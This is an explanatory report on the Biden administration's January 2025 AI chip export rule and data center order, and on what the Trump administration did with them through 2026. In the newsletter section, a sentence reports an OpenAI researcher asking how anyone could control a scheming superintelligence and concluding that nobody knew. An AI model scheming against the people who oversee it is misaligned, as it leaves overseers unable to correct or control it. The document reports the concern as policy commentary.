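# The Biden administration's final AI actions, January 2025, and what became of them

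## US AI policy in the week before Trump's inauguration

In its last full week in office, Joe Biden's administration issued two large measures on artificial intelligence. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the chip rule), which set up worldwide licensing for exports of AI chips. On 14 January, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 (the data center order), which offered federal land to companies to build AI data centers. Both measures built on export controls that had kept the best AI chips from China since October 2022 and on an October 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report to the government. Donald Trump became president on 20 January, and his administration would decide what happened to both measures.

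### Why governments control chips

A company trains an AI model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over text and other data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of its time, takes many thousands of specialized chips wired together and running for weeks or months. Jordan Schneider and Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #99* (2025), gave a market price of $30,000 for one H100, then a standard chip for training. Ten thousand H100s would cost $300 million, and electricity for a cluster of that size would cost more than $10 million a year.

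AI chips are easier to control than training methods, which spread through published papers and researchers who change employers. Ten thousand chips are hard to move unnoticed, and few companies can supply them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's best. US export controls can also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule can extend them to chips made abroad if the maker used American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls.

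BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips count as advanced. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers it handles). An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. When different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts, according to a guide to the controls from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

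### The controls on China and their gaps

The first controls came on 7 October 2022. In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS said that China used advanced chips to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The rule required a license to send China advanced computing chips, or goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer. It also limited China's ability to make its own chips. BIS would by default refuse licenses for equipment going to Chinese-owned factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, and Americans needed a license to help such factories.

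The 2022 rule had a flaw that Nvidia found quickly. It covered a chip only if the chip was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the exchange speed and went on selling to China, legally. One of the resulting products was the H800, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used H800s to train the V3 model that was attracting attention in January 2025 for a reported training cost of about $5.5 million. (Schneider and Ottinger thought a year of DeepSeek's operations would cost closer to $500 million, once hardware and staff came into the sum.)

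BIS rewrote the test on 17 October 2023. It dropped exchange speed and required a license for any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. That left the possibility of buying weaker chips in larger numbers. Simply lowering the threshold would have swept in gaming cards and discontinued hardware, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimeters and so separates modern designs from old ones. A data center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a license if its density reached 5.92. (The H100's is about 19.)

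The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. For the first time, BIS tied a control to the location of a buyer's headquarters. Until then, a Chinese company could buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary. According to CSET, BIS would probably refuse a license for an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, probably approve one for a French cloud company's subsidiary there, and review one for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case.

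Three gaps remained in the chip export rules. The headquarters test applied only if the exporter knew that a Chinese-owned company was party to the sale, which favored buyers who hid their ownership. Much of the world, including Malaysia and Singapore, still needed no license for ordinary purchases, so a middleman could buy chips there and smuggle them to China. The widest gap was that a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent time on one from a cloud provider based elsewhere, even an American one. CSET expected BIS to take this up within a year. By January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarized in *AI #99*, considered the existing rules full of holes and noted that the final customer for computing in Malaysia and Singapore was often ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Mowshowitz partly blamed Nvidia, which in his view had kept to the letter of each rule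 and ignored evasion by others. He could not rule out that DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted.

### Biden's order on AI developers

At home, Biden's main instrument was *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October 2023. Much of its great length dealt with civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The part that bound developers was short and relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies that were training, or planned to train, the most powerful models had to tell the government

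- what training they had under way or planned, and how they protected it against intruders;
- who held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior, such as help with biological weapons.

Until the Commerce Department set a better threshold, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Reaching that capacity takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 16-bit precision. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

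Biden also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models. The rules would address the rental gap only by informing Washington of such rentals. None of these provisions stopped a developer from training or releasing a model.

Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the Republican platform of July 2024 included the promise. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but a regulation such as the chip export rule takes more work to remove because the agency has to publish another rule.

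### 13 to 20 January 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 13 January | BIS releases the chip rule. |
| Tuesday 14 January | Biden signs the data center order. |
| Wednesday 15 January | BIS issues a rule on chip factories and blacklists 16 companies. The AI Safety Institute publishes draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. Biden gives his farewell address. |
| Thursday 16 January | Biden signs an executive order on cybersecurity. *AI #99* appears. |
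| Monday 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110. |

The chip rule was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once while the agency still collects public comments and may amend the text. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, and with some provisions until January 2026. Trump's officials therefore had almost four months to decide what to do about it before the main requirements applied.

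The factory rule of 15 January was aimed at chip designers who misstated the performance of their designs to the factories they hired. The older controls had not stopped this, and a factory cannot easily check a designer's claims (JD Supra, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, 2025). In October 2024 TSMC had told the US government that one of its chips had reportedly turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese company (NTD, *US Blacklists Companies, Tightens Export Rules to Prevent Diversion of Chips*, 2025). BIS now required a license for certain advanced chips unless an approved designer attested that the chip fell below the threshold, or a factory or approved packaging company had verified the number of transistors (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*,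 2025).

The cybersecurity order of 16 January, Executive Order 14144, had one section on AI. It gave the Defense Department 270 days to start using advanced models for cyber defense and told several agencies to fund research on topics such as the security of AI-written code. Many of the order's projects never began. In June 2025 Trump kept the order but edited it line by line. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) reports that the edits confined the agencies' AI work to automating cybersecurity.

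The draft guidance came from the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's body for testing advanced models. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft, advised developers on how to keep people from using their models to build weapons, attack computer systems or make abusive images. Its seven objectives ranged from identifying the risk before deployment to disclosing how the company had managed it. New appendices applied the advice to chemical, biological and cyber threats. The guidance was voluntary. It cited Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked five days later, as one basis for its advice.

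### The farewell address

Biden gave his farewell address from the Oval Office on the evening of 15 January. Most of the speech, printed in full as *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (2025), concerned the power of the very rich. Biden compared the danger of a "tech-industrial complex" to that of the "military-industrial complex" Dwight Eisenhower had warned of in his 1961 farewell. He gave the example of social media companies giving up on fact-checking. At the time, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos reportedly expected front-row seats at Trump's inauguration, as DW noted.

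Biden then turned to AI, which he called "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time". He said that without safeguards it could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work and national defense. He wanted AI to be safe for all humankind, and he wanted America, not China, to lead its development. He did not mention the chip rule or the data center order.

### A newsletter's record of the week

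*AI #99*, subtitled "Farewell to Biden", is a useful record because Mowshowitz wrote it before anyone knew what Trump would do. It is one issue of his long weekly digest of AI news and commentary. He is open about his view that AI more capable than people could end in human extinction, and he judges politicians by whether they face that risk. He found Biden's farewell address lacking because it listed threats to rights and jobs but not the threat "to us, as in to whether we continue to exist". This is a little harsh, since Biden did speak of "profound possibilities and risks" for humanity, though he never mentioned extinction by AI.

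Mowshowitz also dislikes laws with many side requirements. He calls them "everything bagels", after the bagel with every topping, and he applied the label to both of the week's large measures, the data center order and the chip rule. He wanted effective export controls, but thought they should stick to security and to keeping chips from adversaries. His verdict on the order deserves more weight than his verdict on the rule. He read the order closely enough to leave 23 numbered notes on it, but he declined to read the rule and relied on SemiAnalysis and the political scientist Henry Farrell. He treated both measures as offers to Trump, who could accept, alter or discard them.

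The same issue also covered other AI safety news. In Britain, Prime Minister Keir Starmer accepted all 50 recommendations of an AI plan by the investor Matt Clifford, including special growth zones and twenty times more public computing power. Starmer complained that "fears of a small risk" too often made people miss the opportunity. Mowshowitz found the phrase infuriating and the plan mostly harmless. In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, then only a statement of intent to set safeguards for frontier models; a full version became law in September 2025. Staff at OpenAI kept saying that they knew how to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and would get there soon. Mowshowitz asked his readers only to accept that the staff believed this, not to agree with them. One OpenAI safety researcher, Stephen McAleer, asked online how anyone was supposed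 to control a scheming superintelligence, and concluded thirteen hours later that nobody knew.

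## 13 January: the worldwide licensing rule for AI chips

Until January 2025, companies in much of the world could buy American AI chips without a license. Under the chip rule, BIS required a license for every country, with exceptions for buyers it trusted. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranked the rule among the most ambitious economic and technological policies of Biden's presidency.

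The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasoning in the opening pages of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The older controls kept even small numbers of chips from countries of concern. BIS now also worried about large numbers of chips elsewhere, because training a frontier model takes a large cluster, and any cluster abroad adds to the risk that someone will steal the chips or the finished model. But BIS also expected American developers to need data centers abroad and foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would miss. It therefore tried to allow many chip exports while keeping the largest clusters in the United States and a few allied countries.

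The rule was already legally in force when *AI #99* appeared, though the newsletter called it "proposed" and described it largely from a Bloomberg report on the plan. Companies could use the rule's new exceptions immediately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and chips exported before the 15 May compliance date already counted against its limits.

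### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

News reports sorted the world's countries into three "tiers". The word came from Bloomberg's reporters, not the rule, as Henry Farrell pointed out in *America's plan to control global AI*, an essay on his site Programmable Mutter.

Eighteen allies got the best terms: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A White House fact sheet said, almost accurately, that no restrictions applied to chip sales to them. A buyer needed no license if both it and its ultimate parent company were based in these countries or the United States. But it had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. BIS required a copy of the certificate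 only if the buyer's chips reached a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

BIS said it had chosen countries that guarded against the diversion of technology and whose companies would use AI in line with American interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members qualified. Oracle, the American cloud company, complained in *America Last* (2025) that a leaked draft had named 20 countries and that Switzerland and Poland had disappeared from the list within two weeks.

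Almost nothing changed for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS would refuse licenses by default, including for companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent was in one of these places. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would count as Chinese because a Chinese company, Geely, owns most of it.

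That left about 150 countries, from Israel, India and Singapore to Yemen, and most of the rule's new machinery was for them.

### What the other countries could buy

BIS set all its limits in TPP, while the White House explained them in GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the rule's country cap of 790 million TPP equals roughly 50,000 H100s.

| Limit for buyers in the other countries | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
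|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

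A buyer could get up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and these chips did not count against its country's cap. The buyer had to purchase them directly, not through a distributor, and certify that it was within the limit. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small and that many came from universities and hospitals. The exception loosened the rules for buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, who had needed a license for any quantity since 2023.

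Larger orders needed a license. BIS would normally approve them until the chips licensed to a country reached the cap, and after that it would refuse them. The cap was a single total for 2025 through 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 could get no more chips under ordinary licenses until 2028, except to replace ones that had broken or left the country. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

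Because BIS set the cap in TPP, it would cover fewer chips as chips became more powerful. Patel and colleagues calculated that it would cover only 13,166 units of the GB300, which Nvidia planned to ship in late 2025. One cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance by building a single cluster, at a cost of around $1 billion.

### Data centers approved in advance

Data center operators could avoid the caps by becoming validated end users, which BIS vetted and then allowed to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024. The chip rule split it into a national and a universal kind, and an operator's chips did not count against the country cap under either one.

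A company based outside the embargoed countries could apply to be a national validated end user, with a separate approval needed for each country. Its allowance grew every quarter until the start of 2027, which is how the White House arrived at 320,000 GPUs "over the next two years". BIS set the allowances to keep each company about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

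Universal status was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. A single approval let them build data centers almost anywhere, but paragraph 6 of the security guidelines, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), limited where they could put their chips. A company could have no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

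Suppose an American company owned one million H100s. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and the allied countries combined. It could place up to 250,000 elsewhere, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use the full amount. If it put 70,000 in India, they would be in addition to the 50,000 that other buyers there could get under the country cap, and a second company of the same size could add another 70,000. To send 7,000 more chips to India, the first company would have to own 100,000 more in total.

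Both kinds of operator had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, vet their staff, account for their chips twice a year and open their records to BIS. Their server rooms could not have windows. Mowshowitz's "everything bagel" complaint, which rested partly on the human rights standards in the Bloomberg report, fits the final rule poorly. The rule does require a credible plan for respecting human rights and forbids uses such as unlawful surveillance, but nearly all of the guidelines' 19 paragraphs concern security, ownership and record-keeping.

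### The control on model weights

The chip rule also contained the first US export control specifically for model weights. BIS added an entry to its control list, ECCN 4E091, for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. It covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. A developer would need a license to copy such weights to a server abroad. Foreign customers could still use the models online, because BIS put no new limits on access through apps and programming interfaces.

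BIS treated weights more strictly than chips because a thief can copy weights without limit and more easily remove a model's safeguards. It would refuse licenses by default to companies from outside the allied countries. Companies from the United States and the allied countries could hold the weights without a license anywhere except the embargoed countries, if the facility met security standards by January 2026. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

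Open-weight models, which anyone may download, were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that, for now, their value to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risk. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model, since there would be little reason to steal them. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. In January 2025 it was about twice the computing used to train Llama 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta.

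Further training counted toward the total. A company that privately fine-tuned an open-weight model, training it further for its own purposes, stayed exempt up to 2×10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

The rule had a separate test for synthetic data, which is text that one AI model writes for training another. According to Patel and colleagues, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used data from a closed model, the developer had to add the computing used to generate that data. *AI #99* reported the 10% test without mentioning that it applied only to closed models' output. Patel and colleagues doubted that anyone could calculate the total. Developers produce such data in many steps, often using other models to filter it, and there is no established way to count the operations.

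The rule only partly closed the rental gap in the older controls. American cloud companies had to watch for customers from outside the allied countries who were training a model above the threshold, and ask whether they meant to export the weights. A Chinese company could still rent American chips for smaller jobs. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate, since Washington could easily cut off a company that depended on American clouds.

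### Who objected, and who stood to lose

Nvidia condemned the rule as overreach. *AI #99* quoted the company's claim that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests" before anyone had enforced it, and noted that Nvidia discussed none of the details. Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive, called the rule "highly complex and wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, written while it was still a draft.

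Nvidia and Oracle both had money at stake. Patel and colleagues expected total chip shipments to hold up, because demand would move to the United States and its allies, but expected Nvidia to lose a good deal in the medium term as Chinese buyers lost access. Oracle already had far too much of its computing abroad to meet the limits for universal status, and Microsoft was close to the limit because of its plans in Malaysia. In general, though, the rule favored the biggest American cloud companies. Most of their chips were already in the United States, and the caps would hold back their smaller foreign rivals, so Patel and colleagues called the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

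Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand lost the most, since their companies had been able to buy chips freely. Malaysia alone was building data centers with about three gigawatts of capacity, as much as Meta had used to serve all its traffic worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel and colleagues saw no use except AI for so much capacity in one place. They also reported that chipmakers had legally sold China over a million weaker chips designed to stay just under the thresholds, and the new rule did nothing about those sales. The rule made smuggling harder, but a smuggler could still set up many shell companies and have each one buy under the small-order exception. Huawei had used a network of shell companies to get other goods.

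The charge of overreach is strongest for the rule's treatment of friendly countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* praised the rule as a technocratic achievement but listed its treatment of allies and partners among the drawbacks. Oracle asked what security policy could put Israel in the same category as Yemen. BIS could answer that Israel was free to negotiate a higher cap and that Israeli companies could apply for national status, but a close partner might still resent having to ask.

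Mowshowitz also objected that Biden's officials had drafted the rule without consultation and issued it just before leaving office. The White House claimed ten months of engagement with industry, members of Congress from both parties and foreign governments. Both accounts can be true, because officials can meet companies for ten months without publishing a draft for comment, and an interim final rule lets an agency skip that step. Glueck could attack the text on 5 January only because a draft had leaked. The official record, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), lists 67 public comments, all sent after the rule had taken effect.

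### Would the rule push countries toward China?

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that the caps would reduce demand for American chips and encourage the restricted countries to build computing industries without them. Mowshowitz thought the good argument against such a regime was that it would have these effects and needlessly harm allies.

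The reply is that these countries had no good alternative supplier, at least for a while. On the Lawfare podcast with Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at RAND, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security described the rule as a bet that other countries would struggle to break away from the supply chain for advanced chips, because it is so narrow and depends on so much specialized investment and expertise. Patel and colleagues flatly rejected the claim that Huawei and China could use the rule to gain influence abroad. Egan's argument is persuasive for the three years that the caps covered, but weaker over a longer period, because a country that expects permanent limits has more reason to pay for an inferior alternative.

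### Farrell's five bets

Farrell argued that the rule would work only if five bets proved right, two of them about technology. One was that AI gets more powerful as more computing goes into training it, and that only the most advanced chips are good enough. The other was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to improve itself and pull ever further ahead, was close. Officials estimated that Chinese models were six to 18 months behind American ones. A lead that short would matter a great deal if AGI arrived within it, but much less if progress was slow. Farrell was confident that AGI was not close. Mowshowitz replied that an advantage in chips would matter in almost any case, because the newest models also needed a lot of computing to answer questions.

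DeepSeek's V3 model cast doubt on the bet about chips, because the lab had apparently matched powerful American models cheaply and with weaker hardware. The reported cost of $5.5 million covered only the computing used for training, not the running of the company, but was still remarkably low. Schneider and Ottinger attributed the savings to DeepSeek's control of its own data centers, which let it fit hardware and software closely together.

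V3 was weak evidence against strict chip controls, because it was trained on H800s, which could be legally exported to China until October 2023. V3 was a bigger problem for the control on weights. BIS used the number of training operations to estimate a model's abilities, arguing that more computing gives better results for a fixed model design. But DeepSeek had improved its methods to get more out of each chip. BIS had promised to consider better measures as they appeared. On 20 January DeepSeek released a second model, R1. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says that within a week of the rule's publication, American policy had gone from extreme confidence to self-doubt.

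Two more of Farrell's bets were that export controls could keep chips from China and that BIS could run a scheme of this size. American officials had first thought of export controls as financial sanctions for physical goods. But banks depend on a few central clearing systems that Washington can watch, and no such system exists for chips. Product codes are vague, and chipmakers go as far as the law allows. BIS had too few people and poor information systems, and would now have to track chips in some 150 more countries. Mowshowitz treated these two bets as one and agreed that BIS lacked the money to enforce the rule.

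The last bet was that the Trump administration would want to carry out the plan at all.

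## 14 January: the order to build AI data centers on federal land

A day after the chip rule, which limited how much computing power American companies could place abroad, Biden signed an order to help them build more of it in the United States. Under the order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the government would rent federal land to companies, which would build data centers there at their own expense and on the government's conditions.

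In the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden wrote that the United States could not take its lead for granted and would not let itself be "out-built". His officials argued that building data centers in the United States would make it harder for rivals to get at powerful models and would keep the country from depending on others for access to AI. They also saw a chance to make the AI industry pay for new clean power. Biden promised to do this without lowering environmental standards or raising families' costs.

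### Sites, bids and deadlines

Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three suitable sites, if possible, by 28 February 2025. The total would have been at least six, though *AI #99* reported "three or more". The departments were to favor land near high-voltage lines with spare capacity and near communities that wanted a data center, and to avoid places with poor air quality or endangered species.

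Each site had to suit a "frontier AI data center". The order defined this as a data center that could be used to develop, within a reasonable time, a model roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art, either in performance or in the computing used to develop it. The definition set no number of chips or megawatts, so the standard would rise as the field advanced. The White House spoke of "gigawatt-scale" data centers. One gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to the Associated Press report *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026).

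The departments had until 31 March to announce the sites and invite bids, and until 30 June to name the winners. Bidding would last no more than 30 days. Bidders had to explain how they would finance and build the data center, what AI training they planned to do there, and how they would protect it. If a group of small or medium-sized companies made a qualified bid, at least one such group was supposed to win.

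Agencies would aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz responded to this goal with "excuse me while I laugh". The leases would set targets of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and running at full capacity by 31 December 2027.

### What builders had to accept

The most demanding condition was that a builder obtain enough new clean power to cover the data center's use hour by hour, from plants that could deliver it to the site. Solar power bought at noon would not cover what the servers used at midnight. Clean power included wind, solar, hydroelectric, geothermal and nuclear energy, as well as fossil fuel plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. To help, the Interior Department would look for public land for power plants and designate at least five zones for geothermal energy. Nuclear power could do little to help by 2027, since the order's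 plan for new reactors ran to 2035.

The leases would contain other conditions too. A builder had to

- pay for everything, including power lines, the government's environmental reviews and a market rent;
- follow federal security standards for the buildings, equipment and model weights;
- disclose its investors, and limit the role of any whom the government considered a security risk;
- plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms on fair terms;
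- use an "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in the United States, as far as practicable, or draw up a plan for adopting them.

Mowshowitz thought the chip condition showed a stupid misunderstanding of trade. But the condition was fairly soft, since a company could meet it with a government-approved plan. The White House also listed prevailing wages and high labor standards among the lease obligations, but the order itself made them criteria for choosing winners, along with benefits to the local community.

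### A safety test in the lease

One condition required owners and operators of frontier data centers on the sites to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The institute and the company would then jointly evaluate models for risks to national security and other significant risks. The condition applied to any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, even if the company had trained it elsewhere. Mowshowitz, who skipped many of the smaller requirements, marked this one as an "actual safety requirement".

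No federal statute required developers to let anyone test their models. Biden's 2023 order only made companies report the results of tests, and Trump had promised to revoke it. But as a landlord, the government could make the evaluations a condition of a lease without a new law. Companies that wanted the land, and the help with permits and grid connections that came with it, would have had to agree. A signed lease might also have stayed in force if the order behind it was revoked.

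The protection was still weak. The order set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the institute no power to delay a release. The duty applied to the data center's owner or operator, which might be a different company from the one that developed the models. A developer could also avoid the condition by building on private land.

A separate condition served the military and intelligence agencies. Companies would have to help the government assess how their models could affect national security and, where appropriate, sell it access to the models for security work at market rates or better.

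### Could the agencies hurry?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. Leasing federal land for a huge data center would normally require such a study, while a private project on private land might not. The slowest review, a full environmental impact statement, can take years, and opponents can challenge it in court. The fastest, a categorical exclusion, lets an agency skip a detailed study for types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment.

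Biden told agencies to assign staff to these reviews. He also told the Defense Department to study the general effects of AI data centers once, so that each site's review could reuse the results, and to finish the study around the time bidding closed. Agencies had 60 days to look for possible categorical exclusions and 120 days to propose new ones or adopt those of other agencies.

Mowshowitz thought this amounted to telling agencies to do the reviews quickly and well, and he saw no chance of it working. He asked why, if it did work, they shouldn't use the same plan everywhere. He called the new exclusions "worth a shot" but expected little from them.

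He was right that the order removed no legal requirement. Congress passed NEPA, so a president can only direct how agencies carry it out. The shared study and the exclusions did change procedure, though, and might have saved time on work such as laying cables. It would have been much harder to argue that a gigawatt data center with its own power plants normally has no significant environmental effect.

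The objection applies most strongly to the dates. With winners due on 30 June, agencies would have had six months to finish the reviews and issue every permit, while also consulting tribes and spending up to 90 days on endangered species reviews. Biden also assigned them a study of electricity prices and draft rules for reporting data centers' environmental effects, from the mining of materials onward.

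Mowshowitz also thought the instruction to keep electricity cheap gave officials a reason to build nothing. The order addressed this by making builders pay for the new power plants and lines, but the plants had to be running by the end of 2027.

### The Energy Department's list

Trump left the data center order in force for his first six months. On 3 April 2025, three days after the deadline for inviting bids, the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) listed the candidate sites. They included national laboratories, nuclear weapons sites and two former uranium enrichment plants, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio.

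In its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), the Department of Energy asked companies which sites they preferred, how much power they needed and what lease terms they would want. It was not yet taking bids. The department cited Trump's January order on AI, but its targets were close to Biden's: construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. It also suggested that builders pay all costs, including grid upgrades.

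In *HWG LLP Energy Advisory*, a law firm's note to clients, Bonner, Lev and colleagues (2025) described the request as continuing work similar to what Biden had ordered. They expected the new administration to put less emphasis on clean energy, which it soon did.

### Trump's replacement

On 23 July 2025 Trump revoked the data center order in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order is four pages long in the Federal Register.

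| | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Defense and Energy each find at least three sites and lease them by competition, with deadlines | Interior and Energy offer sites; Defense leases land on bases by competition when it sees fit; no deadlines |
| Power | New clean power to match use every hour | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal named; no clean power requirement |
| Permits | Shared environmental study, categorical exclusions and priority for federal sites | Categorical exclusions, revised pollution rules and faster reviews on federal and private land |
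| Size | No figure; must be able to produce a frontier model | More than 100 megawatts of new demand, or $500 million committed, among other routes |
| Safety testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |

Trump's order covered many more projects. A data center qualified if it needed more than 100 megawatts for AI, even if it didn't train models. Projects to build power lines, turbines or chips for data centers could also qualify. Officials could accept other projects that met neither the power threshold nor the spending threshold.

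On environmental review, Trump relied partly on categorical exclusions, as Biden had. But he went further by telling agencies to presume that federal loans, grants and tax incentives did not trigger a NEPA review if they covered less than half of a project's cost. This came closer to what Mowshowitz had wanted, because it could take some projects out of the process altogether. It did little for data centers on federal land, where the lease itself can trigger a review.

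Trump also told the Commerce Department to start a financial support program for data center projects, whereas Biden had mainly wanted builders to cover their own costs. Trump dropped Biden's conditions on labor, American chips, model weights and computing for startups.

### The sites by December 2026

A day after Trump's order, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) named four sites for the next stage: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina. The largest project has since gone to Portsmouth, which was not one of the four.

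In March 2026 SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, announced a 10-gigawatt campus at Portsmouth and held a groundbreaking ceremony. In August OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of it for 20 years, Forster (2026) reported for the local public broadcaster in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. SB Energy expects to have the first 800 megawatts ready in 2028, powered mostly by the existing grid, and to finish the campus in 2032. It plans to build more than 9 gigawatts of gas power for the rest. Biden's lease terms would have required those plants to capture nearly all their carbon dioxide. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay the full cost of grid upgrades, which was another of Biden's conditions.

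It is not clear how much of the campus will stand on federal land. SB Energy's permit applications to the state described several data centers on just over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant. By mid-November the company had halved the project area in its application because of concerns about cultural sites (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*).

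On 18 November county commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet finalized at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The term sheet provides for up to 17 buildings, each of which would be exempt from property tax for 15 years (Pike County, 2026). In return, local schools and governments would receive $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17. The county still described construction as "expected to begin in 2026".

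Paducah is further behind. The Department of Energy invited offers in November 2025 and chose its developers in July 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The investment firm Brookfield will build a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus, and NextEra Energy will supply 2 gigawatts of new gas power along with batteries. Kentucky regulators still had to approve the power agreement. The department expects the cleanup of the old uranium plant to continue around the campus until 2065.

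In July 2026, the government chose the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at Savannah River, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). The department promoted two locations at Oak Ridge in October 2025 and asked for proposals, but by August 2026 it was not accepting any and had turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

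| Step | Biden's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
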